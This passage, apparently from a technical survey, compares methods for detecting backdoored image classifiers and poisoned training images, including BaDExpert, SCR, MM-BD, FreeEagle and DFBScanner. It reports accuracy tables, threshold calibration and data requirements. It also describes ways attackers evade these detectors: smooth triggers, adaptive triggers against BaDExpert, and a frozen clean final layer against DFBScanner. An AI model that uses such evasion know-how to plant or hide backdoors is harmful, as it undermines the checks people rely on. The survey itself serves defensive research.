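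To train the detector, the defender makes an altered copy of each clean image by adding a white or coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second image. A six-layer convolutional network then learns to tell the transformed originals from the transformed copies. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used all 50,000 clean training images. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, which proposes a rival detector, also used all 50,000 to rebuild this one. As with ArcGen, a defender with that much clean data may not need the suspect model.

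On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.5% of images with a BadNets patch and at least 96% of images with each of six other triggers. The same kind of detector trained on ordinary pixels, without the transform, caught only 1.4% of the BadNets images.

Zeng and colleagues also tested what happens when the clean images come from the wrong dataset. They reported overall accuracy and the share of triggered images caught. Half of the test images were clean, so these two figures also give the false-positive rate. The table shows averages over seven triggers for CIFAR-10 and the German signs, and over five for the Chinese signs. "Tuned" means the researchers fine-tuned the detector on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies.

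| Tested on | Clean training images | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 2% |
| German signs | German signs | 98% | 12% |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 63% |
| German signs | CIFAR-10, tuned | 91% | about 17% |
| Chinese signs | German signs | 93% | 71% |
| Chinese signs | German signs, tuned | 97% | 33% |
| Chinese signs | CIFAR-10 | 96% | 76% |
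| Chinese signs | CIFAR-10, tuned | 93% | 25% |
| Chinese signs | Both | 94% | 61% |
| Chinese signs | Both, tuned | 97% | 29% |

The mismatch barely affected the share of triggered images caught, but it made the detector flag most clean images too. The detector had apparently learned what is normal for CIFAR-10, so it flagged clean road signs as abnormal. Tuning on 100 German signs brought false alarms close to the level of a detector trained on 35,288 of them, but it also reduced detection of blended triggers on German signs from 96% to 46%. The same tuning did not cause such a drop on Chinese signs, and Zeng and colleagues attributed the difference to how closely the datasets resembled each other.

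They concluded that a defender without the original training data can rely on large public datasets. That conclusion is too strong for the Chinese signs, where even the best version rejected a quarter of the clean images. They also suspected that the size of the clean dataset matters for transfer. Combining CIFAR-10 with the German signs reduced false alarms before tuning. The advantage was less clear after tuning, when the combination caught more triggered images than CIFAR-10 alone but also raised more false alarms.

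### Triggers without sharp edges

The altered copies are guesses about what triggers look like, as are the random attacks used to train MNTD. A trigger that adds no high frequencies can therefore escape. One such attack, WaNet, slightly warps the image. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, the rebuilt frequency detector flagged 3.7% of WaNet images on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% of clean ones, so it could barely tell them apart. It also caught only 59% of images from SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 1.4% of BadNets images, possibly because the patch was a much smaller part of the picture.

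Zeng and colleagues designed an evasive trigger by repeatedly filtering out its high frequencies while keeping it effective. On German traffic signs, this trigger worked 97.9% of the time, and the detector caught 55% of the images that carried it. Fine-tuning the detector on examples of this trigger raised its detection rate to 86%.

The smooth trigger also evaded MNTD, whose AUC on CIFAR-10 models fell to 0.08. After the researchers added smooth triggers to its shadow models, AUC rose to 0.69. Both detectors improved once their training examples included such triggers, but a defender would have had to anticipate them.

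### Making the suspect model forget its normal task

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the suspect model's own backdoor instead of guessing the trigger. The defender copies the suspect model and fine-tunes the copy on clean images, with each label deliberately shifted to the next class. One pass with a very small learning rate is enough to damage the copy's normal abilities. The backdoor survives, probably because none of the images contains the trigger, so the copy never learns to ignore it.

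Xie and colleagues call this copy the backdoor expert. In their CIFAR-10 tests, its accuracy on clean images typically fell by about 50 percentage points, while its response to the trigger hardly changed. The learning rate has to be small, because a rate ten times higher could erase the backdoor too.

The defender also makes a second copy and fine-tunes it on the same images with their correct labels, this time with a large learning rate. This weakens the backdoor and keeps much of the normal task. When an input $x$ arrives, the suspect model $M$ predicts a class $\hat{y}$, and the defender checks how confident the repaired copy $M'$ and the expert $B$ are in that class:

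$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\text{confidence of } M' \text{ in } \hat{y}}{\text{confidence of } B \text{ in } \hat{y}}.$$

A low score is suspicious. Here are two hypothetical inputs.

| Input | Suspect model's answer | Repaired copy's confidence | Expert's confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | Cat | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Cat with a trigger | Dog | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

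The expert can no longer recognise cats but still recognises the trigger, so its output supports the second answer and not the first. In practice, Xie and colleagues used a modified score that also flags inputs on which only one of the two copies gives strong evidence.

They used 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for ImageNet, far fewer than the frequency detector needed. AUC averaged 99.0% across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and was 99.7% for WaNet. At a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 5.1%. Results on German traffic signs and ImageNet were similar or better. These were excellent results for 2024, but the researchers set each threshold to reject exactly 1% of clean images, which a defender could only approximate.

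In the same paper, Xie and colleagues tested the published, pretrained frequency detector and measured an AUC of about 75% for most attacks on CIFAR-10. They had added noise to the test images for this measurement, and the detector had learned to treat noise as a sign of tampering, so noisy clean images probably caused many of the false alarms. On German traffic signs without this noise, the detector rejected about a third of the clean images that the model had classified correctly.

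### Fewer clean images for BaDExpert

Xie and colleagues compared BaDExpert with SCALE-UP on two CIFAR-10 attacks as they reduced the size of the clean set. SCALE-UP, which can work without clean images, repeatedly brightens an image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same.

| Clean images | BaDExpert, patch | BaDExpert, blended | SCALE-UP, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 72.9% | 79.8% |
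| 200 | 100.0% | 91.2% | 79.9% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 95.1% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 80.0% |

With 100 images, the method still detected the patch easily but became worse than SCALE-UP at detecting the blended trigger. A defender who tested only on patches would therefore underestimate how much clean data the method needs.

The drop comes mainly from the repaired copy, which needs more data than the expert because it has to relearn the normal task after the large learning rate disrupts it. Its accuracy recovered to about 80% with 2,000 images but only about 60% with 1,000. A less accurate copy disagrees with the suspect model on more clean images, which makes those images look triggered. The expert alone had an AUC of about 95% against the blended attack over a range of clean-set sizes, and Xie and colleagues could separate the backdoor from the normal task to some extent with as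 few as one or ten images.

The researchers varied the number of clean images but did not test contaminated or out-of-distribution sets. Contamination could damage both copies. If some supposedly clean images contained the trigger, fine-tuning on wrong labels would train the expert to stop responding to the trigger. If those images also had the attacker's label, fine-tuning the repaired copy would reinforce the backdoor. Xie and colleagues suggest taking clean images from the model's test set, photographing new ones in a secure place or inspecting incoming images by hand, but inspection would miss a trigger too faint to see.

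An attacker who knows the method can optimise a trigger that still fools the suspect model but not the expert. This attack lowered the average detection AUC to 87.0% for a patch backdoor and 57.6% for a blended one, although the most evasive triggers were more visible or less reliable.

### Mismatched clean data in backdoor removal

The evidence on mismatched data is more direct for methods that repair a backdoored model. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares clean sets from the original distribution with synthetic and out-of-distribution sets. Good in-distribution data was important for successful repair, and repairs were much less effective with data from other sources.

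This study measures backdoor removal, not detection. A method can fail to remove a backdoor and still reveal that one exists, so the study's results are not detection rates. They are relevant to BaDExpert, however, because one of its two copies is a repaired model.

To test the effect of a poor repair, Xie and colleagues replaced their repaired copy with one from Fine-Pruning, a method that removes inactive neurons and had failed against 9 of the 12 attacks. BaDExpert's average AUC fell only from 99.0% to 96.3%, because the expert compensated for most of the failures. But for an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, AUC fell from 99.1% to 66.6%. Repairing the model with clean images from the wrong distribution could cause similar failures if the backdoor remains in the repaired copy.

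### Comparing training images with clean references

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different task, finding the poisoned images in a training set. The method assumes the defender has the whole suspect dataset and a few labelled clean images for every class, called references. The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data, even though the classifier may learn the backdoor, and then uses one of the classifier's later layers to turn each image into a list of features.

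Clean images of the same class can differ a lot, so distance from the class average is a poor measure of suspicion. SCR instead builds a separate comparison for each image by mixing the references from its class. With features $\mathbf{h}$ for the image and $\mathbf{h}^r_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}^r_m$ for the references, it finds the weights that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\mathbf{h}-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\mathbf{h}^r_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j^2,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j=1.$$

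The second term, with strength $\lambda$, discourages reliance on a few references. The residual is the image's features minus the best mixture. Suppose there are only two features, $\lambda$ is zero, and the references are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their mixtures fill the triangle between those points.

| Hypothetical image | Features | Closest mixture | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
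| Unusual clean image | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Poisoned image | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Another poisoned image | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | (0, −3) |

The unusual clean image also has a large residual, so a large residual alone does not show that an image is poisoned. The two poisoned images have different features but the same residual, because the same trigger shifted both. To find such shared shifts, SCR models the residuals in each class as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift $\mathbf{u}$. It then compares the size of $\mathbf{u}$ across classes and selects any class whose shift is far above the median. Within a selected class, each image's score is the length of its residual in the direction of $\mathbf{u}$.

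With 30 references per class, SCR gave these averages over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Total references | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Caught by the best of eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 68.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87.0% |

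SCR caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting, including those from WaNet, and flagged no images in the unpoisoned datasets. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the classifiers, the average attack success rate was below 1%. SCR did much better than the older methods in these tests, though all three datasets consist of small images.

The false alarms fall only in the selected classes, so those classes can lose a larger share of their clean images than the dataset as a whole. For a blended attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, SCR flagged about 550 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones. If all the flagged clean images came from one class, that class lost about 11% of its clean images. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy on the target class after retraining was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images.

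SCR also assumes that the attack has a single target class. If an attack shifted every class to the next one, most or all classes could show a strong shift, and none would stand out. Yang, Huang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

### How many references SCR needs, and how clean they must be

Yang, Huang and colleagues varied the number of references per class from 3 to 50. Detection was poor with very few references and improved until it levelled off at about 30. Beyond that, extra references mainly reduced false alarms.

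There are two reasons why a small set hurts. A few references cannot represent the variety within a class, so more clean images have large residuals. The threshold also has to be higher, because SCR estimates it from the references' own scores. With mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the threshold is

$$\tau=\bar{s}+t_{0.99,\,m-1}\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1m},$$

where $t_{0.99,\,m-1}$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample.

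| References in the class | Threshold above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 standard deviations |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 |

With three references, a poisoned image needs a much more extreme score to raise an alarm. By 30 references, this small-sample effect has almost disappeared, which is consistent with detection levelling off at that point.

The main experiments treat every reference as trustworthy, but a poisoned reference could greatly weaken detection. If the point (1, −3) in the example above became a reference, SCR could reproduce the first poisoned image exactly, leaving no residual, and the second image's residual would shrink.

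The defender therefore can't simply take references from the suspect dataset. Several of the tested attacks poisoned 10% of the target class. If a defender picked 30 images from that class at random, the chance that all of them were clean would be about $0.9^{30}$, or 4%. References from another source would avoid this danger, but they might not match the dataset. For example, a reference set of studio photographs could leave the same kind of residual in every outdoor photograph, and SCR might wrongly flag that residual as a trigger if it appeared mainly in one class.

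### Setting a threshold from clean scores

Clean data also determines the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm, even if the detector needs no training. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) set this threshold with conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. The defender scores some clean calibration images and chooses the threshold from the ranked scores. This works with any detector's score and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

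The simplest version extends the rule that a new clean case has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of outscoring $n$ others from the same source. With high scores being suspicious, the defender can compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

and flag the image if $p$ is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate. The smallest possible value of $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so this is the lowest non-zero rate that the defender can control. With 19 calibration images it is 1/20, or 5%. A defender who wants 1% needs 99. With fewer than 19, a 5% limit would prevent the detector from ever raising an alarm.

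This rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a higher one. If the threshold is the highest of 19 clean scores, there is a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that more than 10% of future clean images will score above it.

Xian and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the particular calibration set that the defender has. For a maximum false-positive rate $a$ and an accepted probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, they choose the threshold so that the share of calibration scores at or below it is

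$$1-a+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is a safety margin for an unlucky sample. The guarantee holds only if $a$ is larger than this margin. The next table compares it with the rank method when $\delta$ is 5%. The third column gives the rate that a threshold set at the highest calibration score would not exceed for 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration images | Average rate with the highest score as threshold | Rate met by 95% of calibration sets | Smallest rate covered by Xian and colleagues' guarantee |
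|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 14.6% | 31% |
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.3% |

Xian and colleagues used 1,000 clean images by default, too few for their formal guarantee to cover a 1% false-positive rate. The third column shows that much of this limit comes from their cautious formula, because the highest of 999 scores is a much stricter threshold than the guarantee can confirm.

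They applied the method to a detector that measures how far an input's activations are from the average for clean images, adjusting for how much the activations normally vary. Depending on the attack, the detector's AUC was 0.92 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 to 0.99 on German traffic signs. Its measured false-positive rates agreed with the theory. The calibration and test images came from the same distribution, as the theory requires.

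### When calibration images and real inputs differ

The guarantee depends on a new clean image being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If new clean images tend to score higher than the calibration images, they will take the top ranks too often. Suppose calibration scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. If a new camera raises the average clean score to 1 without changing the spread, the same threshold flags 26% of clean images. If the average rises to 2, it flags 64%. Collecting more calibration images from the old camera would not fix this, because their scores would still follow the old distribution.

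The frequency detector is a real example, although Zeng and colleagues did not use conformal calibration. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images but 63% of clean German road signs. Thresholds for other detectors also vary between datasets. For Beatrix, which detects unusual combinations of activations, *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* cites suitable thresholds of about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on German road signs.

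Even when calibration images resemble new inputs, their scores can differ if the detector was fine-tuned on them. Xie and colleagues suggest setting BaDExpert's threshold with the same clean images that they use to fine-tune its two copies of the model. The expert has learned wrong labels for those images and the repaired copy has learned the right ones, so the images will probably look cleaner than new ones. A threshold meant to flag 1% of clean inputs could then flag more. The defender can avoid this by keeping some clean images only for calibration, but this leaves fewer for fine-tuning.

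SCR has a related problem. Its threshold should flag about 1% of clean images in a class, but when Yang, Huang and colleagues applied it to every class instead of only the selected ones, it flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images, depending on the dataset. They attribute this to SCR's use of the training images to choose the direction of the shift, which can pick up accidental patterns that the references do not share. The training images then score higher in that direction even when all of them are clean. Selecting suspicious classes first hides most of this error but does not correct the threshold.

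A defender who notices a shift can recalibrate on recent inputs, but must first check that they are clean. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed attacks, so contaminated calibration data can make the detector useless without breaking the guarantee. With 19 calibration images, a single triggered one could raise the threshold to the scores that triggered inputs receive. With 1,000 images and a 5% limit, Xian and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at the eighth-highest score, so eight triggered images, less than 1% of the set, could have the same effect.

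## Detectors built to work without clean data or reference models

A defender who has one suspect model and little or no clean data can still compare the model's classes. Most backdoors send triggered inputs to a single target class, so that class should look different from the rest. Several detectors search for such a class without training an auxiliary classifier. They still need a threshold for how different a class must be before they flag the model, and some need reference models to set it.

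### Trigger search with a few clean images

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) uses a form of trigger inversion. It searches for a faint pattern, as small as possible, that makes the model assign at least 80% of the clean images from a source class to a chosen target class. If the model has a backdoor between those two classes, a very small pattern is enough, because the trigger is one such pattern. Other pairs of classes usually need much larger patterns.

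A model with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the detector records $r$, the reciprocal of the pattern's size, so a backdoor gives an unusually large value. Only nine pairs share any one target class, so the detector treats the 81 smallest values as normal and fits a probability distribution to them. If $G(r)$ is the fitted probability that a normal value is at most $r$, the chance that the largest of 90 normal values would reach the observed maximum is

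$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{90}.$$

The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is below 0.05. If a single normal value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the observed maximum, $p$ is 0.086 because there were 90 chances for this to happen, and the detector raises no alarm. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, $p$ is 0.009 and the detector flags the model.

Fitting the distribution to all 90 values, instead of setting aside the nine largest, lowered the share of backdoored models caught from 92–100% to 44–52%, because the backdoor's own values then helped define what counted as normal.

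The main test used CIFAR-10, with 25 models for each of three attacks and 25 clean models. Given 100 clean images per class, the method detected at least 92% of the models in each backdoored group and flagged no clean models. Another test varied the number of images per class (5, 10, 25, 50 and 100) on the 25 models whose trigger changed four pixels. Accuracy was above 80% with 10 images per class (100 in total) and levelled off above 25 per class.

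A very small set probably hurts detection because a few images are easier to push into another class than many. With five images, the pattern has to move only four of them, so ordinary pairs of classes also need smaller patterns and the backdoor stands out less. The researchers varied the clean set only for backdoored models, so it is unclear whether a small set also causes more false alarms. All the clean images came from CIFAR-10's test set, so they closely matched the training data.

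The figure of 25 images also depends on the trigger, because the search assumes a faint pattern added to the whole image or to a few pixels. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), by a team that includes all three of the earlier researchers, retested the method with 100 clean images per class. The method detected 93% to 100% of CIFAR-10 models with added patterns but only 13% to 23% of those with patches, and it flagged 23% of the clean models. More clean images would be unlikely to help it find patches, because it searches for a different kind of trigger. In the original study, a version that searched for changes in the first layer's features did detect patches.

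### FreeEagle's invented features

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues) replaces clean images with numbers generated partly by the suspect model's own layers. The method is intended for operators of model-sharing platforms, who often receive models without test data. FreeEagle splits the network at a middle layer. The earlier layers turn an image into features, and the later layers turn those features into class probabilities.

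For each class $c$, FreeEagle starts with random features $\mathbf{z}$ and adjusts them until the later layers strongly favour that class. It minimises

$$-\ln P_c(\mathbf{z})+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|,$$

where $P_c(\mathbf{z})$ is the probability of class $c$ and the second term keeps the features small. The result is a dummy example of the class. No image needs to correspond to it.

The later layers also give each dummy example small probabilities for the wrong classes. In a backdoored model, the target class tends to receive a little more than the others, because the later layers have learned to favour it over the source classes. FreeEagle averages these stray probabilities for each class and measures how far the highest average, $v_{\max}$, stands above the rest:

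$$M=\frac{v_{\max}-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the averages. In one set of CIFAR-10 examples, $M$ was 0.96 for a clean model, 3.68 for one backdoored model and only 0.40 for another. Dogs and cats look alike, so the dummy dog already gave "cat" a raised probability in the clean model. The weak backdoor in the second backdoored model raised the probability of another class, so the highest one stood out less.

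To catch both cases, Fu and colleagues score a model by how far $M$ is from a typical clean value, which they set to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. The three models score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60. This works, but the typical value is information about clean models, so the method no longer compares only the classes within one model.

Setting the threshold requires even more outside information. For each combination of dataset, architecture and attack, the researchers used 30% of their clean and backdoored models to choose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. FreeEagle then caught 70% to 100% of the remaining models with patch, blended or photo-filter triggers. When they evaluated all the datasets, architectures and attacks together, it caught 65% with a false-positive rate of 4%. The second result is more relevant to a platform that doesn't know which attack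 to expect, but it still depends on labelled reference models.

### MM-BD and class margins

MM-BD avoids this by setting its threshold from the suspect model alone. It looks for an input that makes the model as sure as possible of each class. If $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's logit for class $c$ on input $\mathbf{x}$, the detector finds the largest margin over the runner-up:

$$r_c=\max_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[g_c(\mathbf{x})-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(\mathbf{x})\Big].$$

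It starts from 30 random images, changes the pixels step by step to increase the margin, and keeps the best result. The final image usually need not resemble anything in the training data.

Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor's target class to have an unusually large margin. Natural features of a class vary from photograph to photograph, while a trigger is much the same each time and has to override whatever else is in the picture. A simple linear model shows why this takes a strong response. Let each class have a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, and suppose the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean image $\mathbf{x}$ from source class $s$, and the same image with an added trigger $\mathbf{v}$ and target label $t$,

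$$(\mathbf{w}_s-\mathbf{w}_t)\cdot\mathbf{x}\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v})\ge\tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $\mathbf{x}$ and leaves

$$(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)\cdot\mathbf{v}\ge2\tau.$$

The trigger must first cancel the source class's lead of $\tau$ and then give the target class a lead of its own. This is only a guide for deep networks, because the other classes' maximum margins are not guaranteed to stay small.

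MM-BD fits a distribution to the margins of all the classes except the highest, then computes a $p$-value for the highest, much as the trigger search does. It flags the model if the $p$-value is below 0.05. This threshold should give a 5% false-positive rate, but CIFAR-10 leaves only nine margins for fitting the distribution, and MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean models. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, which leaves 99 margins, MM-BD flagged none of 30 clean models.

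Across the four datasets, MM-BD detected 73% to 100% of the backdoored models in each group of ordinary attacks. It did worse when the backdoor was weak. With an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged, it detected 1 of 10 models when the trigger worked 11% of the time, 6 of 10 at 65%, and all 10 at 94%.

Using the other classes as the reference also requires most of them to be normal. If an attack gives every class its own trigger, no normal classes are left, so Wang and colleagues had to use clean models to find a suitable threshold. A clean model can also look backdoored if one class had far more training examples than the others. The method cannot estimate a normal spread for a two-class model because only one margin remains.

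### MM-BD and trained detectors on the same models

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with MNTD on CIFAR-10. MNTD detected 83% of models with an ordinary patch trigger but at most 10% of those with a one-pixel trigger, while MM-BD detected at least 83% in each of these groups. MNTD also wrongly flagged 27% of the clean models. It took 32 hours to prepare, while MM-BD took 27 seconds per model, so MM-BD would take less total time unless the defender had more than about 4,200 models to inspect for the same task.

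Yang and colleagues compared MM-BD with ArcGen, which trains its features to hide a model's architecture. The table also includes their MNTD results for the same patch attacks. Each cell gives two average AUCs, first for SENet18 and ResNet18, which were in the trained detectors' reference sets, and then for MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which were not.

| Dataset | MNTD | MM-BD | ArcGen |
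|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.88 → 0.53 | 0.95 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.82 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.90 → 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.94 → 0.61 | 0.93 → 0.82 |

MM-BD uses no reference models but generally beats MNTD, which does, so poorly matched reference models can be worse than none. ArcGen usually does better than both, but it needs a large clean dataset and 1,536 reference models.

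The drop in MM-BD's scores is surprising because MM-BD is not trained on reference models and so cannot be affected by an architecture's absence from them. MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 may be harder to inspect, which would also explain some of the drop in the trained detectors' scores. Unfamiliarity still matters, since MNTD's AUC for MobileNetV2 on GTSRB was 0.57 when the reference set lacked that architecture and 0.80 to 0.88 when it was included.

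MM-BD, which uses no reference models, did no better than chance on three vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. MNTD and ArcGen both scored at least 0.73 on the same models, even though the reference models they trained on included no transformers.

### How a backdoor changes the final layer

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector that reads only the weights and biases of the suspect model's final layer, without running the model. This is a narrower version of the weight analysis that teams used in TrojAI.

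The final layer receives a list of features $\mathbf{f}$ and computes the score $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}+b_i$ for each class $i$. Suppose a trigger changes the features by $\boldsymbol\delta$. For the target class $t$ to beat the correct class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$,

$$(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{f}+(b_t-b_j)+(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\boldsymbol\delta\ge\Delta.$$

The first two terms sum to the target class's score minus the correct class's score on the clean image, which is negative because the correct class scores higher. If a clean cat photograph scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog" to score at least 1 more than "cat", the trigger term must be at least 5. The network can achieve this by increasing the target's weights in the direction of $\boldsymbol\delta$. A higher bias $b_t$ also helps, but it raises the target's score on clean images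 too, so a large increase would reduce accuracy on them.

Ordinary training pushes the weights and bias this way. When a triggered image has the target label and the model gives that label a probability $p_t$, the gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{w}_t}=(p_t-1)(\mathbf{f}+\boldsymbol\delta),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t}=p_t-1.$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient. Because $p_t$ is less than 1, the bias rises, and so does each weight whose feature is positive. With $p_t=0.1$, a feature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step adds 0.018 to the weight and 0.009 to the bias. Clean images of every class raise their own class's weights and bias in the same way, but the triggered images also raise those of the target class.

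A backdoor does not have to make the final layer look unusual. The earlier layers could give a cat image with the trigger the same features as an ordinary dog image, and the final layer would then need no special weights. Yu and colleagues found that the signs of a backdoor differed between networks. Some had a high average weight for the target class, one had a high bias, and others showed a change only in the spread of the weights.

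DFBScanner computes up to 62 indicators for each class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and the similarity to other classes' weights. It averages the chosen indicators into one score per class and flags the model if the cosine similarity between its list of scores and the average list for clean models is below a threshold. Suppose the clean average for a hypothetical four-class task is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A model with scores (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.99. One with scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.87, and its third class is the suspected target.

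### DFBScanner's results and its reference models

The benchmark for DFBScanner has 5,124 backdoored models and 382 clean ones, covering 12 architectures and four image datasets. The best-known result, a true-positive rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95% (two false alarms), comes from a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the main collection of 4,320 backdoored models and all 382 clean ones, the true-positive rate was 97.22%, but the false-positive rate was 4.19% (16 false alarms). Each check took about 1 millisecond on an ordinary processor.

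Yu and colleagues call the method data-free, and it needs no images to check a model. However, the average clean scores and the threshold come from a separate configuration set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. The researchers also used this labelled set to choose the indicators. The most accurate version has its own indicators, clean average and threshold for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, so the set has an average of about nine clean models per combination.

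This is another form of reference requirement, and training those models requires images. The clean average also contains one number per class, in a fixed order, so a defender whose suspect model recognises different classes would need new clean models for that task, as they would with MNTD.

The choice of indicators is the least important part of this requirement. The table shows results on the smaller benchmark for different ways of choosing the indicators.

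| Indicators | True positives | False positives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 95.92% | 4.23% | 728 ms |
| One selection for every model | 96.25% | 2.86% | 720 ms |
| One selection per dataset | 96.83% | 1.90% | 133 ms |
| One selection per dataset and architecture | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.06 ms |

Using all the indicators reduces accuracy only slightly, so a defender could skip the selection and still catch most backdoors, though the checks would be much slower. The choice of attacks in the configuration set also made little difference. With a random half of the attacks for each combination, true-positive rates on the main collection fell by at most two percentage points.

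The clean average and threshold are harder to do without. In a test with no configuration set, the researchers mixed a few backdoored models with the clean models that shared their dataset and architecture. They compared each model with the others and flagged those with unusually low average similarity.

| Backdoored models in each batch | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
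| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

These excellent results show that the defender doesn't need labels, but each batch contained 11 to 25 clean models, which served as an unlabelled reference set. The method could work for a platform with many similar uploads, but not for a customer with a single model.

All the clean models for a given dataset also followed the same basic training recipe. The evaluation included no clean models with a different learning rate or training length, the kind of change that made MNTD fail. Learning rate and training length both affect final-layer weights, so the false-positive rate could be higher on models from unrelated developers.

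On the smaller benchmark, FreeEagle caught only 38% of backdoored models and flagged 12% of clean ones. MM-BD caught only 39% and flagged 21%, even though Yu and colleagues adjusted its threshold for each dataset and architecture. They attribute MM-BD's poor result to the small number of architectures in its original tests. Although they were promoting their own detector, the weak scores on new architectures in the ArcGen study support their explanation.

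An attacker can evade DFBScanner by taking the final layer from a clean model, freezing it, and training the backdoor into the earlier layers. Detection then fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. The trigger's success rate dropped by 8 to 9 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3, losses that many attackers would probably accept. FreeEagle looks at more layers and is harder to evade this way.

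### Unrelated images and generated triggers

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024) copes with missing matched data by using images that belong to none of the suspect model's classes. A good classifier should have low confidence on these images. The method makes small changes to them to raise the model's confidence, and treats an unusually large rise as a sign of a backdoor. The idea is that a backdoor leaves regions where the model readily classifies an unfamiliar input as a familiar one.

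Such images are easy to find, since a defender checking a road-sign classifier can use photographs of almost anything else. The defender still has to know how large a rise is normal. If that differs between architectures and training recipes, suitable clean models would again be useful.

*DISTIL* (2025) needs no images from the defender. It generates candidate triggers with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, and uses the suspect classifier to guide the process. An unrestricted search over pixels often finds meaningless noise that would fool a clean model too. Restricting the search to patterns the diffusion model can produce should make this less likely.

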